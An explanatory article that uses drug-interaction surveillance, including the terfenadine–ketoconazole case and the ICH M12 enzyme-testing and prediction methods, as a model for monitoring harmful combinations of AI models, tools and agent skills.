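# Drug interaction surveillance as a model for detecting hazardous combinations of AI systems

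## Why combinations cannot all be tested before use

A drug interaction is a change in one drug's effect caused by taking another with it. Some interactions are useful, and doctors combine certain medicines to produce them, but others injure or kill. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, mostly based on trials that test each drug by itself, but patients often take several together. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) cites an estimate that interactions account for around 30% of unexpected adverse events, meaning harm that follows treatment. Pharmacologists predict interactions from how drugs work, and they search the reports of harm that arrive once a drug is on sale. This search is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use.

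Artificial intelligence now presents a similar problem. A developer checks a model, or a tool that a model can operate, and finds it safe, but someone else then connects it to other models and tools. Several researchers have proposed adapting drug safety methods for AI, and how far this is possible depends on how those methods work.

### Counting the combinations

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n drugs, because each drug can be paired with n − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A pharmacy with 1,500 drugs, a round number for illustration, has 1,124,250 pairs. The number of triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, or about 561 million. Both counts leave out the dose, the order in which a patient starts the medicines and the state of the patient's kidneys.

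Testing every pair in a trial of 3,000 people would require some 3.4 billion volunteers, about two-fifths of humanity. Testing every triple would require 1.7 trillion. Most of these trials would probably find no major interaction. *Assessing Associations of Three Types of Higher‐Risk Medication Use and Mortality*, a study of older Americans, relied on a published list of 10,000 major interactions, which is less than 1% of the imaginary pharmacy's 1,124,250 pairs. The comparison is loose, because the list was not drawn from that pharmacy and may omit dangerous pairs that nobody has looked for. Still, dangerous pairs seem to be a small minority, and the main difficulty is finding them.

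The numbers are smaller for a single patient but grow in the same way. Five drugs make 10 possible pairs, and ten drugs make 45. Five is also the usual threshold for "polypharmacy", the use of many medicines together, though *Appropriateness over Numbers*, a review of medication in older adults, treats that figure as a convention with no biological basis.

*Prescription Drug Use Among US Adults* (Monroy-Iglesias, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 16.7% of US adults in the period from 2017 to March 2020 had taken at least five prescription drugs in the previous 30 days, up from 7.8% in 1999–2000. Among people aged 65 or older, the share was 40.7%. The national health survey behind these figures has stopped collecting prescription data, so it has no later figures. *Polypharmacy Prevalence Among Older Adults* (Gatt Bonanno, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2025) found that 36.2% of people aged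 65 or older in 27 European countries and Israel took at least five medicines in 2021–22, including supplements and medicines bought without a prescription.

### What approval trials leave out

Approval trials capture little of this mixing. They test whether one drug works and is safe, and other medicines would make its effects harder to isolate. As Noguchi and colleagues note, the trials therefore usually exclude patients taking several drugs, who are the most likely to suffer an interaction.

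Trials are also small, usually with no more than 3,000 participants according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), which applies drug safety methods to AI. Suppose all 3,000 take the new drug and it seriously harms one patient in 10,000. The chance that the trial produces even one case is about 26% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If one participant in a hundred also takes a particular second drug, only 30 people take the pair. A harm that affects one in a hundred of them has the same 26% chance of appearing (1 − 0.99³⁰), so the trial is as likely to miss it as to miss a harm from the new drug alone that is a hundred times rarer. Even one case would be weak evidence that the drugs caused the harm, because people in trials also fall ill for other reasons.

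### Two kinds of interaction

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes how much of another reaches the body's tissues. The body clears simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine, largely through an enzyme in the liver and gut. The antibiotic clarithromycin blocks that enzyme. A patient on simvastatin who takes clarithromycin for a chest infection soon has far more simvastatin in the blood than the prescriber intended, which can destroy muscle. Here clarithromycin is the precipitant, the drug that causes the interaction, and simvastatin is the object, the drug whose level or effect changes.

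In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same bodily function, so their effects add up or oppose each other without any change in drug levels. For example, sleeping pills and the older hay fever antihistamines both cause drowsiness. A person who takes both at bedtime may be unfit to drive the next morning, even if the effect of either alone would have worn off. The words "precipitant" and "object" fit such a case poorly, since each drug adds to the other's effect.

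A pharmacokinetic interaction shows up in blood samples, so researchers can detect it in a small group of healthy volunteers before anyone is harmed. The result also helps predict other interactions, because a drug that blocks an enzyme is likely to affect every other drug that the enzyme removes. A pharmacodynamic interaction doesn't change blood levels, so researchers have to measure the effect itself. If the effect is rare, such as a dangerous heart rhythm, a small study will probably include no cases of it.

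### From prediction to withdrawal

Since nobody can test every pair, drug safety work proceeds by narrowing the field first and watching for mistakes afterwards.

1. Pharmacologists predict which pairs are likely to interact, from laboratory work on the enzymes that break drugs down and from each drug's known effects.
2. Companies run small trials of a few pairs, often with an index drug, a well-studied medicine that stands for every drug that acts on the same enzyme.
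3. Once a drug is on sale, regulators collect reports of suspected harm.
4. Analysts search the reports for suspicious patterns, and investigators try to confirm what they find with evidence of other kinds, such as patient records or laboratory experiments.
5. Regulators warn doctors and patients, forbid the combination or, if that fails, take a drug off the market.

The third step relies on spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected harm from a drug that clinicians, patients or companies send to a central database. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) codes the events in these reports with a standard medical vocabulary, so that the same event is recorded in the same terms even when doctors word it differently. The FDA's database was called FAERS for years, and much of the research literature still uses that name. The FDA moved the data to a successor, AEMS, on March 11, 2026.

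Analysts search the database for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new hazard and call for investigation. A signal does not prove the hazard, because people report some harms and not others. The database also does not count the patients who took the same two drugs together without harm, so analysts cannot calculate the pair's risk directly from it.

Confirming that a drug caused harm can begin with a single patient. Balendran and colleagues describe two classic tests. In a dechallenge, the doctor stops the drug to see whether the harm goes away, and in a rechallenge, the doctor gives it again to see whether the harm returns. Assessors then grade the link as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", with further grades for cases they cannot assess. The tests are harder to interpret when a patient takes two drugs. If the patient stops one of them and recovers, the harm may have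 come from the combination or from that drug alone.

The later steps of this arrangement begin only after somebody has been hurt, so good prediction and quick reading of the reports are important.

### AI components, checked singly and joined later

AI systems increasingly reach users as separate parts. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software tools, for example to run commands, browse the web or send messages. A team that builds a whole agent can test its parts together. Microsoft's *Tool-space Interference* gives the example of Magentic-One, whose developers can adjust any part of the system when two parts work badly together. But the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, lets developers package tools for other people's agents, so two tools may run together for the first time on a user's computer. Users can also install skills, which are packages of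 instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that security scanners check skills one at a time, even though users install them together.

A hazardous AI combination is a set of AI models, tools or settings that each pass their own checks but can cause harm together. Software far simpler than AI shows how this can happen. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes two booksellers who in 2011 let programs set their Amazon prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book. One program charged 0.9963 times the other seller's price, to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner did not have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if a customer ordered. Each rule makes commercial sense, but together they multiplied the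 price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.27, every day until it reached $23,698,655.93. Testing either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the runaway growth came from the product of the two multipliers.

*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the usual safeguards assume one model answering one user, whereas language models now take each other's output as input, and a group of them may fail even if each behaves well. In *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, Athni (2026) describes a hypothetical emergency department where one system misreads an X-ray as a simple fracture and two others, which assign rooms and staff, act on the mistake. Athni says these risks are not yet well studied.

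### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021, the American physician Peter Embi introduced the term algorithmovigilance for the proposal to borrow from drug safety. Embi (2024) defines it as the methods for evaluating and monitoring algorithms in health care, and for understanding and preventing their adverse effects. According to the Regenstrief Institute, Embi argued that an algorithm performs differently with different data, settings and users, so a helpful tool can become harmful even if nobody alters it. Embi's team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center has since put the idea into practice with VAMOS, a system for monitoring the AI in use there (Healthcare Innovation, *VAMOS Collaborative*).

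Balendran and colleagues describe which drug surveillance practices medical AI could adopt. Hospitals would keep evaluating a system after its approval, at other sites and on later patients. Anyone who comes into contact with the system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction", and a common vocabulary would make the reports comparable. To find the cause, investigators would reproduce the error and then remove or vary one component at a time, which engineers call ablation. Ablation serves the same purpose as dechallenge and rechallenge (stopping a drug and then restarting it), but engineers can often repeat it offline, without putting patients at risk. Each system would come with a leaflet listing its known adverse events by seriousness and frequency. Balendran and colleagues admit that the parallel is imperfect, because developers can update an AI system much more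 easily than a company can change a drug, and because the system's performance depends on the workplace and on the other software around it.

Their report form touches on interactions by asking for details of other systems that influenced the model's decision, such as a scanner or a program that prepares the images, much as a drug report lists the patient's other medicines. But the form is meant to explain a single case, and they do not suggest searching the collected reports for recurring combinations. Later accounts have widened the idea in other directions. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* includes user behaviour, complaints and unequal access under algorithmovigilance, but does not list interactions between AI systems.

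*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI, a term it traces to medical databases such as FAERS. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes classifying each type of AI harm by phase, with phases such as rare emergence and rapid expansion. It also calls for better data on exposure, the lack of which weakens drug reports too. Both papers address AI incidents in general.

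Existing proposals for addressing interactions between AI systems cover only parts of the drug method. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Each provider must do this separately, and may know little about what its customers run alongside its product. Failure-First, a small research group, has used the drug analogy to suggest testing AI safety measures in pairs, based on a hypothesis it calls untested.

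Chiodo and Müller go furthest towards overseeing interactions themselves. They want a public register of important algorithmic systems, licences for the people who build or deploy them, and automatic cut-offs that trip when an algorithm's behaviour changes abruptly. They argue that even a partial register would help, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Registering 10% of systems would leave 81% of pairs (0.9²) with neither system registered, a reduction of 19%. The register would record which systems exist and where they operate, but Chiodo and Müller do not propose a pooled database of harm reports in which analysts could look for pairs of components that keep appearing together.

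## Terfenadine and ketoconazole: an interaction discovered after approval

Terfenadine, sold in the United States as Seldane, relieved hay fever without making people drowsy. Taken with the antifungal drug ketoconazole, it could cause a fatal heart rhythm disturbance. Doctors recognised the danger about five years after terfenadine was approved, when millions of people had already taken it.

### Approval and wide use

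The FDA approved terfenadine on May 8, 1985. It was the first antihistamine on the US market that caused no more drowsiness than a placebo in trials. In a 1982 trial of nearly 400 patients, 19% of those on an older antihistamine became drowsy, compared with 7.6% of those on terfenadine, according to a history of the drug on the medical education site EMCrit. The fullest official account of what happened after approval is *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997), the FDA's notice proposing to withdraw the drug.

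By 1988 terfenadine accounted for an estimated 60% of US antihistamine prescriptions. By 1991, according to EMCrit, US doctors had written 17 million prescriptions for it and "worldwide use" had reached 100 million. The worldwide figure may count prescriptions, and one patient can fill several, so the number of people who took the drug is uncertain. By 1990, when doctors recognised the hazard, certainly millions of people and perhaps tens of millions had taken it.

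### The first published case

In 1989 doctors described a patient whose heart rhythm failed after an overdose of terfenadine. In December 1990 Monahan and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the same had happened to a patient on a normal dose. She was a woman of 39 taking the recommended 60 mg of terfenadine twice a day, along with an antibiotic, cefaclor, for sinusitis. After eight days she added ketoconazole for the early symptoms of a yeast infection (NEJM Clinician, 1990). According to the FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use*, she was treating herself with 200 mg of ketoconazole twice a day. About three days later she began to have spells of lightheadedness and fainting.

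Her electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, showed a very long QT interval, which is the time the heart's main pumping chambers take to fire and reset for the next beat. Her QTc, the interval corrected for heart rate, was 655 milliseconds. In women, a QTc above about 470 suggests a risk of dangerous rhythms. In hospital she had episodes of torsades de pointes, a very fast rhythm in which the heart pumps little blood. Her episodes stopped without treatment. When that happens, the patient may only faint, but an episode can also turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal unless someone quickly reverses it.

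Tests found nothing else wrong with her heart, and after seven days without the drugs her QTc was a normal 429 milliseconds. This recovery, known as a dechallenge, could not show which drug had caused the problem, because she had stopped them all. However, a blood test on admission found 57 nanograms of terfenadine per millilitre, and earlier trials suggested that a normal dose should produce 10 or less. Monahan and colleagues inferred that ketoconazole had blocked the enzyme that breaks terfenadine down.

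The FDA acted before this article appeared. In June 1990 one of its advisory committees named ketoconazole and related antifungals, and antibiotics such as erythromycin, as risk factors for torsades in people on terfenadine. In August the agency ordered the manufacturer to send doctors a warning letter. The agency may have known of this patient before publication. Unlike a warning letter, the article gave doctors a measured account of how the harm might have happened, which other researchers could test.

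### How ketoconazole makes terfenadine dangerous

A swallowed drug passes through the gut wall and the liver before it reaches the rest of the body. Both contain CYP3A4, the most important of the CYP enzymes, which are found mainly in the liver and break down most drugs. CYP3A4 converts almost all the terfenadine into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy without affecting the heart's potassium channels. People who took terfenadine were therefore, in the FDA's words, "exposed primarily to fexofenadine manufactured by their body".

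Ketoconazole blocks CYP3A4, so unconverted terfenadine enters the bloodstream with each dose and builds up. Heart muscle cells reset after each beat by letting potassium flow out through channels in their outer membrane. Terfenadine blocks one of these, the hERG channel, so the cells take longer to reset and the QT interval lengthens. Cells that reset late can fire again at the wrong moment, which can start torsades.

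This interaction is pharmacokinetic, with ketoconazole as the precipitant and terfenadine as the object. Erythromycin, clarithromycin and the antifungal itraconazole also block CYP3A4 and create the same hazard. Severe liver disease also creates it, because a damaged liver converts less terfenadine.

Blocking the enzyme that breaks down a drug does not always endanger the heart. Loratadine, another non-drowsy antihistamine, also builds up when a patient takes ketoconazole. But *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* (Wiśniowska, Tylutki and colleagues, 2016) reports that taking loratadine with enzyme blockers lengthened the QT interval no more than taking the blockers with a placebo. Terfenadine was dangerous because it is toxic to the heart and a second drug could stop the body from breaking it down as it normally did.

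### The volunteer studies

Peter Honig and colleagues tested this explanation in a study published in 1993. Six healthy volunteers took 60 mg of terfenadine twice a day for a week and then added 200 mg of ketoconazole twice a day, the doses the patient had taken. According to NEJM Clinician (1993), all six then had measurable terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval. The changes were worrying enough that four of them stopped ketoconazole in less than a week.

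Honig's group ran similar studies with other CYP3A4 blockers, each on six to nine people. Wiśniowska and colleagues compare these and other terfenadine studies. On terfenadine alone, only some of Honig's volunteers reached 5 nanograms per millilitre, the lowest concentration the test could measure. Across the studies, terfenadine alone raised the average QTc by 1 to 18 milliseconds. The rise was 82 milliseconds with ketoconazole and 1 millisecond with azithromycin, an antibiotic that hardly blocks the enzyme.

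Honig's team measured the drug level and the QT interval, which change before torsades occurs, and both changed in all six volunteers. Six people were too few to estimate how often the combination causes torsades, but the study did not depend on that estimate. The volunteers took terfenadine alone and then both drugs, so the comparison could not separate the interaction from any effect of ketoconazole by itself. A later trial with bilastine, another antihistamine, suggests that ketoconazole lengthens the QT interval somewhat. The loratadine trials make it unlikely that this effect explains the 82-millisecond increase.

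The volunteers' hearts also varied widely in how they responded to the extra terfenadine. This helps explain why the hazard went unnoticed for years, because many patients must have taken such a pair without obvious harm.

### Why trials of terfenadine alone missed the danger

Thousands of patients had taken terfenadine in trials before its approval. EMCrit cites an estimate that torsades later occurred in between one in 28,500 and one in 57,000 users. At those rates, even a trial of 3,000 people would probably include no case.

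Even a trial of 100,000 volunteers would not have revealed the danger if they all took terfenadine alone. CYP3A4 would have converted nearly all of the drug to fexofenadine before it could reach the heart, so the trial would mostly have tested the safety of fexofenadine. Animal tests had the same limitation. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses, points out that the laboratory species also convert terfenadine efficiently, and that no routine animal or laboratory test for QT lengthening existed at the time.

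In the trials, terfenadine alone raised the QTc by an average of 6 milliseconds over the period between doses, which seemed unremarkable. The average rise at its peak was 18 milliseconds, but according to EMCrit that figure went unreported. Researchers had little reason to look further, because antihistamines had no history of disturbing the heart, and before the 1980s specialists had regarded a longer QT interval as a sign that a drug for irregular heartbeat was working.

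The decisive experiment used six people and took about two weeks. The same experiment would have revealed the interaction before approval if somebody had known which second drug to test.

### What the report databases held

Analysts later looked for the interaction in databases of spontaneous reports. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which then held more than 3 million reports. Only 27 of them named both terfenadine and ketoconazole, but five of those, almost a fifth, also named ventricular fibrillation. *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database* (Thakrar, Borel Grundschober and Doessegger, 2007) counted cases of torsades in the FDA's database.

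| Drugs named | VigiBase: reports of ventricular fibrillation (Norén) | FDA database: torsades among reported events (Thakrar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs | 5 of 27 (19%) | 7 of 502 (1.4%) |
| Terfenadine without ketoconazole | 58 of 6,056 (1.0%) | 54 of 23,683 (0.23%) |
| Ketoconazole without terfenadine | 6 of 5,044 (0.12%) | 12 of 11,088 (0.11%) |
| Neither | 3,626 of 3,164,987 (0.11%) | 1,497 of 4,947,013 (0.03%) |

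These are shares of reports, not risks to patients, and the two columns count different things. But in both databases, the harm makes up a far larger share of reports for the pair than for either drug without the other. Norén also checked how age, sex, country and other drugs were linked to ventricular fibrillation in terfenadine reports, and ketoconazole had the strongest link. The FDA figures are less clear, because only one of the two statistical tests that Thakrar and colleagues applied flagged the pair.

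The two analyses do not show that a database search would have found the interaction before doctors did. Both used reports collected over many years to look for an interaction that was already well known. Publicity may have encouraged doctors to report such cases and to mention both drugs, and neither analysis was limited to the reports that had arrived by 1990. No one ran such searches at that time. Routine statistical screening of the WHO database began in 1998, and it compared one drug with one type of harm at a time. That kind of screening might have picked out terfenadine, since ventricular fibrillation was about nine times as common in reports on the drug as in the whole database, but it would not have identified ketoconazole as the interacting drug.

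Monahan and colleagues needed only one patient to explain the interaction because they knew when she added each drug, how much terfenadine was in her blood, and what her heart tracings showed during and after the illness. Spontaneous reports rarely include drug levels. The explanation also implied that other drugs that block the same enzyme as ketoconazole would be dangerous with terfenadine.

The discovery also depended on luck. The patient survived, the hospital recorded the abnormal rhythm, and someone thought to measure her terfenadine level. If she had died at home, an autopsy would probably have found nothing, because a rhythm disturbance leaves no trace. A single death like that is weak evidence, so collected reports are more useful. By 1992 the manufacturer had received 177 reports of sudden death in otherwise healthy people taking terfenadine, according to EMCrit, though some of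 them may have died of other causes.

### Warnings and withdrawal

On July 7, 1992, before Honig's study appeared in print, the FDA (1992) announced a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. Under the warning, doctors were not to prescribe terfenadine to anyone taking ketoconazole or erythromycin, or to patients with serious liver disease. The manufacturer sent the warning to 600,000 health professionals. Its successor, Hoechst Marion Roussel, put the number of warning letters sent to doctors between August 1990 and 1996 at 1.2 million.

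The campaign helped. Between 1990 and the first half of 1994, the number of times pharmacists dispensed terfenadine and a forbidden drug on the same day fell by 84%. But terfenadine stayed popular, and The Spokesman-Review reported 6.5 million US prescriptions from January to November 1996. Three studies published that year found that patients were still receiving terfenadine with forbidden drugs, and one showed that pharmacies' interaction-checking software missed some cases.

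The FDA concluded that the risk would remain even if doctors and pharmacists did everything right. Patients kept leftover terfenadine and took it the next season, long after they had heard the warning. By then, a different doctor might have prescribed one of the drugs that must not be taken with it. The list of those drugs also grew as companies introduced new medicines. The FDA's *Seldane Labeling Changes* (1997) added a new blood pressure drug, mibefradil, and warned about several others, including HIV medicines.

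Until 1996 the FDA judged that terfenadine's benefits outweighed this risk. Loratadine was available, but some patients might do better on terfenadine or be unable to tolerate the alternatives. That judgement changed after July 25, 1996, when the FDA approved fexofenadine, the substance responsible for terfenadine's benefits. The agency had encouraged the manufacturer to develop it. Patients could now take fexofenadine directly, so terfenadine had no added benefit to justify its risk. In January 1997 the FDA proposed to withdraw terfenadine's approval.

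The manufacturer had a commercial reason to withdraw terfenadine, since its exclusive rights to the drug were ending and it was the only seller of fexofenadine. It stopped distributing terfenadine in the United States on February 1, 1998 (FDA, 1998), and the FDA ended the drug's approval on November 4 (second FDA notice on terfenadine, 1998).

Terfenadine remained in use elsewhere. *Torsade de pointes associated with long-term antiretroviral drugs* describes a 38-year-old woman whose dermatologist prescribed it for hives in July 2021 without knowing that she was taking HIV drugs. One of them, ritonavir, strongly blocks CYP3A4. On the third day she lost consciousness, and an ambulance crew used a defibrillator to stop ventricular fibrillation.

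Regulators also changed what companies must find out before approval. International guidelines now call for laboratory tests to see whether a new drug blocks the hERG channel and studies of its effect on the QT interval in people.

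## Predicting interactions from shared metabolic pathways

Monahan and colleagues attributed the terfenadine case to a blocked enzyme, and drug companies now apply the same reasoning to new drugs before selling them. A few enzymes break down most medicines, so a company can test a drug against those enzymes instead of against every other drug.

Regulators and companies set out the method in ICH M12, a guideline they agreed on in May 2024 through the International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug regulation across countries. The European Medicines Agency's edition, *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024), took effect on November 30, 2024. The American edition, FDA's *M12 Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

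### Testing each drug against a short list of enzymes

M12 focuses on seven enzymes: CYP1A2, CYP2B6, CYP2C8, CYP2C9, CYP2C19, CYP2D6 and CYP3A, which covers CYP3A4 and the closely related CYP3A5. For each enzyme, the company has to answer whether it breaks the drug down and whether the drug blocks it. That makes 14 questions per drug, or 21,000 for a pharmacy with 1,500 drugs, compared with 1.1 million possible drug pairs. The gap widens as the pharmacy grows, because one more drug adds 14 questions but 1,500 pairs.

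Researchers can combine the answers to predict which pairs of drugs may interact. If drug A blocks CYP2D6, and CYP2D6 breaks down drug B, then A is a likely precipitant and B a likely object, even if nobody has taken the two together.

In practice there are more than 14 questions per drug. Some drugs make the body produce more of an enzyme. This effect, called induction, lowers the level of the object drug and can make a treatment fail. M12 also covers nine transporters, which are proteins that carry drugs into or out of cells. Three questions for each enzyme and two for each transporter make 39 per drug, or 58,500 for the whole pharmacy, which is still only about 5% of the number of pairs.

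### Laboratory tests and the cut-off

To find out which enzymes break a drug down, laboratories incubate it with human liver cells or with extracts containing the liver's enzymes. *Evaluation of Pharmacokinetic Drug–Drug Interactions* (Peng, Cheng and Xie, 2021) describes how chemists add substances that each block one enzyme. If the drug breaks down far more slowly when CYP3A is blocked, then CYP3A normally breaks down much of it. These tests cannot measure how much of the drug leaves through the kidneys, so the company also gives the drug to volunteers and measures how much of the dose comes out in their urine and faeces. An enzyme responsible for at least 25% of the drug's elimination generally needs further study in people.

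To test whether the new drug blocks an enzyme, a laboratory mixes the enzyme with a substance it normally breaks down. For CYP3A, this is often the sedative midazolam. The laboratory then adds the drug at increasing concentrations and measures how much the breakdown slows. From these measurements, it calculates the inhibition constant, Ki. In the simplest case, Ki is the concentration of the drug that halves the enzyme's activity, so a lower Ki means a more potent blocker.

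The company then compares Ki with the highest concentration the drug reaches in patients' blood at the largest recommended dose. It counts only the unbound drug, because drug attached to blood proteins cannot reach the enzyme. Under M12, the company can rule out this kind of blocking in the liver if the unbound peak concentration divided by Ki is below 0.02. A drug with a Ki of 5 micromoles per litre and an unbound peak of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.01, so it passes. If the peak were 0.5, the ratio would be 0.1 and the company would have to investigate further.

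At the cut-off, the enzyme loses about 2% of its activity. The level of an object drug that depended entirely on this enzyme would rise by about 2%, too little for a doctor to notice. The smallest increase that M12 classifies as an interaction is 25%, which by the same calculation would require a ratio of 0.25, more than 12 times the cut-off. Some margin is necessary because the concentration of a swallowed drug in the liver can exceed its peak in the rest of the blood.

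Several other tests cover what this one misses:

- **Blocking in the gut.** A swallowed drug can also block the CYP3A in the gut wall, where it is far more concentrated than in the blood. The company divides the dose by 250 millilitres to estimate that concentration, and can rule out a problem if the result is less than 10 times Ki.
- **Lasting damage to an enzyme.** Some drugs disable the enzyme permanently, so their effect continues after they have left the body, until the body has made new enzyme. CYP3A4 in the liver has a half-life of about 36 hours. Laboratories detect such drugs by leaving them with the enzyme for a while before adding the test substance.
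- **Induction.** Laboratories expose liver cells from at least three donors to the drug. The company has to look further if, in the cells of even one donor, the genetic message for making an enzyme at least doubles and increases with the dose.

A drug that fails one of these tests may still not cause an important interaction in people. The company can next use a mathematical model to predict how much the drug would change the level of an object drug. If the predicted level is between 80% and 125% of normal, the company needs no trial for that enzyme. Otherwise, it usually tests the drug in volunteers.

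M12 also recommends that companies learn which enzymes break a drug down before they first give it to patients, and whether it blocks the main enzymes before they start larger trials. Until they have this information, they may have to exclude patients who take certain other medicines.

### Trials with index drugs

The trial measures exposure, the total amount of drug the blood carries over time. Researchers plot the drug's concentration in the blood after a dose and calculate the area under the curve (AUC). The exposure ratio is the object's AUC with the precipitant divided by its AUC without it. Most of these trials use healthy volunteers, preferably with each volunteer taking the object both alone and with the precipitant. Researchers generally use the precipitant's highest recommended dose to find the largest effect it could have.

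For the partner, the company chooses an index drug, whose behaviour with one enzyme researchers already know well. M12 lists these examples:

| Enzyme | Index objects | Index precipitants that block the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| CYP1A2 | caffeine | fluvoxamine |
| CYP2B6 | bupropion (imperfect, as other enzymes also act on it) | no strong one available |
| CYP2C8 | repaglinide | gemfibrozil |
| CYP2C9 | warfarin, flurbiprofen, tolbutamide | fluconazole (moderate) |
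| CYP2C19 | omeprazole | fluvoxamine, fluconazole |
| CYP2D6 | desipramine, dextromethorphan, nebivolol | fluoxetine, paroxetine |
| CYP3A | midazolam, triazolam | clarithromycin, itraconazole |

To test a new drug as a precipitant, the company gives it with an index object that is sensitive to changes in the enzyme. The result places the new drug in a class:

| Class | If it blocks the enzyme, the object's exposure rises | If it induces the enzyme, the object's exposure falls |
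|---|---|---|
| Strong | at least 5-fold | by at least 80% |
| Moderate | 2-fold to just under 5-fold | by 50% to just under 80% |
| Weak | 1.25-fold to just under 2-fold | by 20% to just under 50% |

The class depends on the dose. *Improving the Working Models for Drug–Drug Interactions* (Nguyen, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) lists results for an experimental drug, BI-12, which 12 volunteers took with midazolam. A 100 mg dose of BI-12 raised midazolam exposure 2.5-fold, a moderate effect, and a 500 mg dose raised it 9.3-fold, a strong one. M12 therefore classifies drugs by their effect at the highest dose doctors would use.

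To test a new drug as an object, the company gives it with a strong index precipitant. Suppose itraconazole, a strong CYP3A blocker, raises the new drug's exposure sixfold. Clarithromycin is also a strong CYP3A blocker, so the company can expect a similar rise without another trial. The drug's label can then warn against strong CYP3A blockers as a group, including any that reach the market later.

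If itraconazole doesn't change the new drug's exposure, weaker CYP3A blockers shouldn't either, and the company needs no more trials for that enzyme. But if the laboratory had predicted a large change, it may have picked the wrong enzyme, and the company should look for another route by which the drug leaves the body. A large rise in exposure is less informative about weaker blockers because it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain with them. The company would need a model or a second trial to find out.

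### Calculating the size of an interaction

A short formula predicts the exposure ratio for any object and any precipitant that blocks its enzyme. Peng and colleagues call it the modified Rowland–Matin model:

exposure ratio = 1 / ( fm / (1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm) )

- **fm** is the fraction of the object's elimination that normally goes through the blocked enzyme. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **I** is the unbound concentration of the precipitant.
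- **Ki** is the precipitant's inhibition constant for that enzyme, in the same units as I.

The denominator is the share of normal elimination that remains. The blocked enzyme normally handles a share fm, and the precipitant divides the enzyme's activity by 1 + I/Ki. All other routes still handle their usual share, 1 − fm. Exposure is inversely proportional to the elimination rate, so halving the rate doubles the exposure, and the exposure ratio is 1 divided by the remaining share.

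If a precipitant's concentration is 10 times its Ki, the enzyme works at 1/11 of its normal rate. For an object with fm = 0.95, the remaining elimination is 0.95/11 + 0.05, or about 0.136 of normal, and exposure rises 7.3-fold. For an object with fm = 0.5, it is 0.5/11 + 0.5, or about 0.545 of normal, and exposure rises only 1.8-fold. The same dose of the same precipitant thus has a strong effect on one object and a weak effect on the other, which is why M12 defines the classes by the effect on a sensitive index object.

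Because the other routes stay open, exposure could rise by a factor of no more than 1/(1 − fm), even if the precipitant stopped the enzyme completely. That limit is 20-fold for the first object and twofold for the second. When fm is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the predicted rise. With I/Ki still at 10, an fm of 0.90 gives a 5.5-fold rise, while an fm of 0.99, which a laboratory could easily confuse with 0.90, gives a 10-fold rise.

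The formula needs one fact about the object and one about the precipitant, which researchers can measure in separate experiments. *Quantitative prediction of intravenous drug interactions* gives a simpler form, 1/(1 − CR × IR). CR is the share of the object's elimination that the enzyme handles, the same quantity as fm. IR is the share of the enzyme's activity that the precipitant removes. In the example above, CR is 0.95 and IR is 10/11, which again gives 7.3.

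Researchers can also calculate these numbers from trial results. *Analysis of Clinical Drug-Drug Interaction Data To Predict Magnitudes of Uncharacterized Interactions* does this for HIV drugs and the medicines patients take with them, starting with midazolam, whose dependence on CYP3A is known. Suppose CYP3A handles 95% of midazolam's elimination, and a precipitant raises midazolam exposure fivefold in a trial. The precipitant's IR is then (1 − 1/5)/0.95, or 0.84. If an earlier trial showed that CYP3A handles 70% of another drug's elimination, the formula predicts that the precipitant will raise that drug's exposure 2.4-fold, though nobody has tested the pair. Such predictions describe the average trial participant. The HIV analysis used only trials in which at least 80% of participants were white, because the amounts of these enzymes can differ between ethnic groups.

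The full equation in M12 adds the gut, lasting damage to the enzyme, and induction:

exposure ratio = 1 / ( Ag × Bg × Cg × (1 − Fg) + Fg ) × 1 / ( Ah × Bh × Ch × fm + (1 − fm) )

The first factor describes the gut (g) and the second the liver (h). A, B and C are the multiples by which reversible blocking, lasting damage and induction change the enzyme's activity. Fg is the share of the absorbed dose that normally gets through the gut wall intact. If there is only reversible blocking, and only in the liver, then Ah is 1/(1 + I/Ki) and the equation reduces to the short formula. If half of the object normally gets through the gut wall intact and the precipitant also stops the gut enzyme completely, the first factor is 2, and the 7.3-fold rise becomes almost 15-fold.

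### How accurate the predictions have been

Both formulas are static models, which assume that the precipitant's concentration stays constant. Modellers usually choose the peak concentration, and Peng and colleagues say that most static models therefore overestimate interactions. The main alternative is a physiologically based model, which represents the gut, liver and bloodstream as connected compartments and simulates how the concentrations of both drugs rise and fall. It needs more data, but it can account for doses taken hours apart and for differences between patients.

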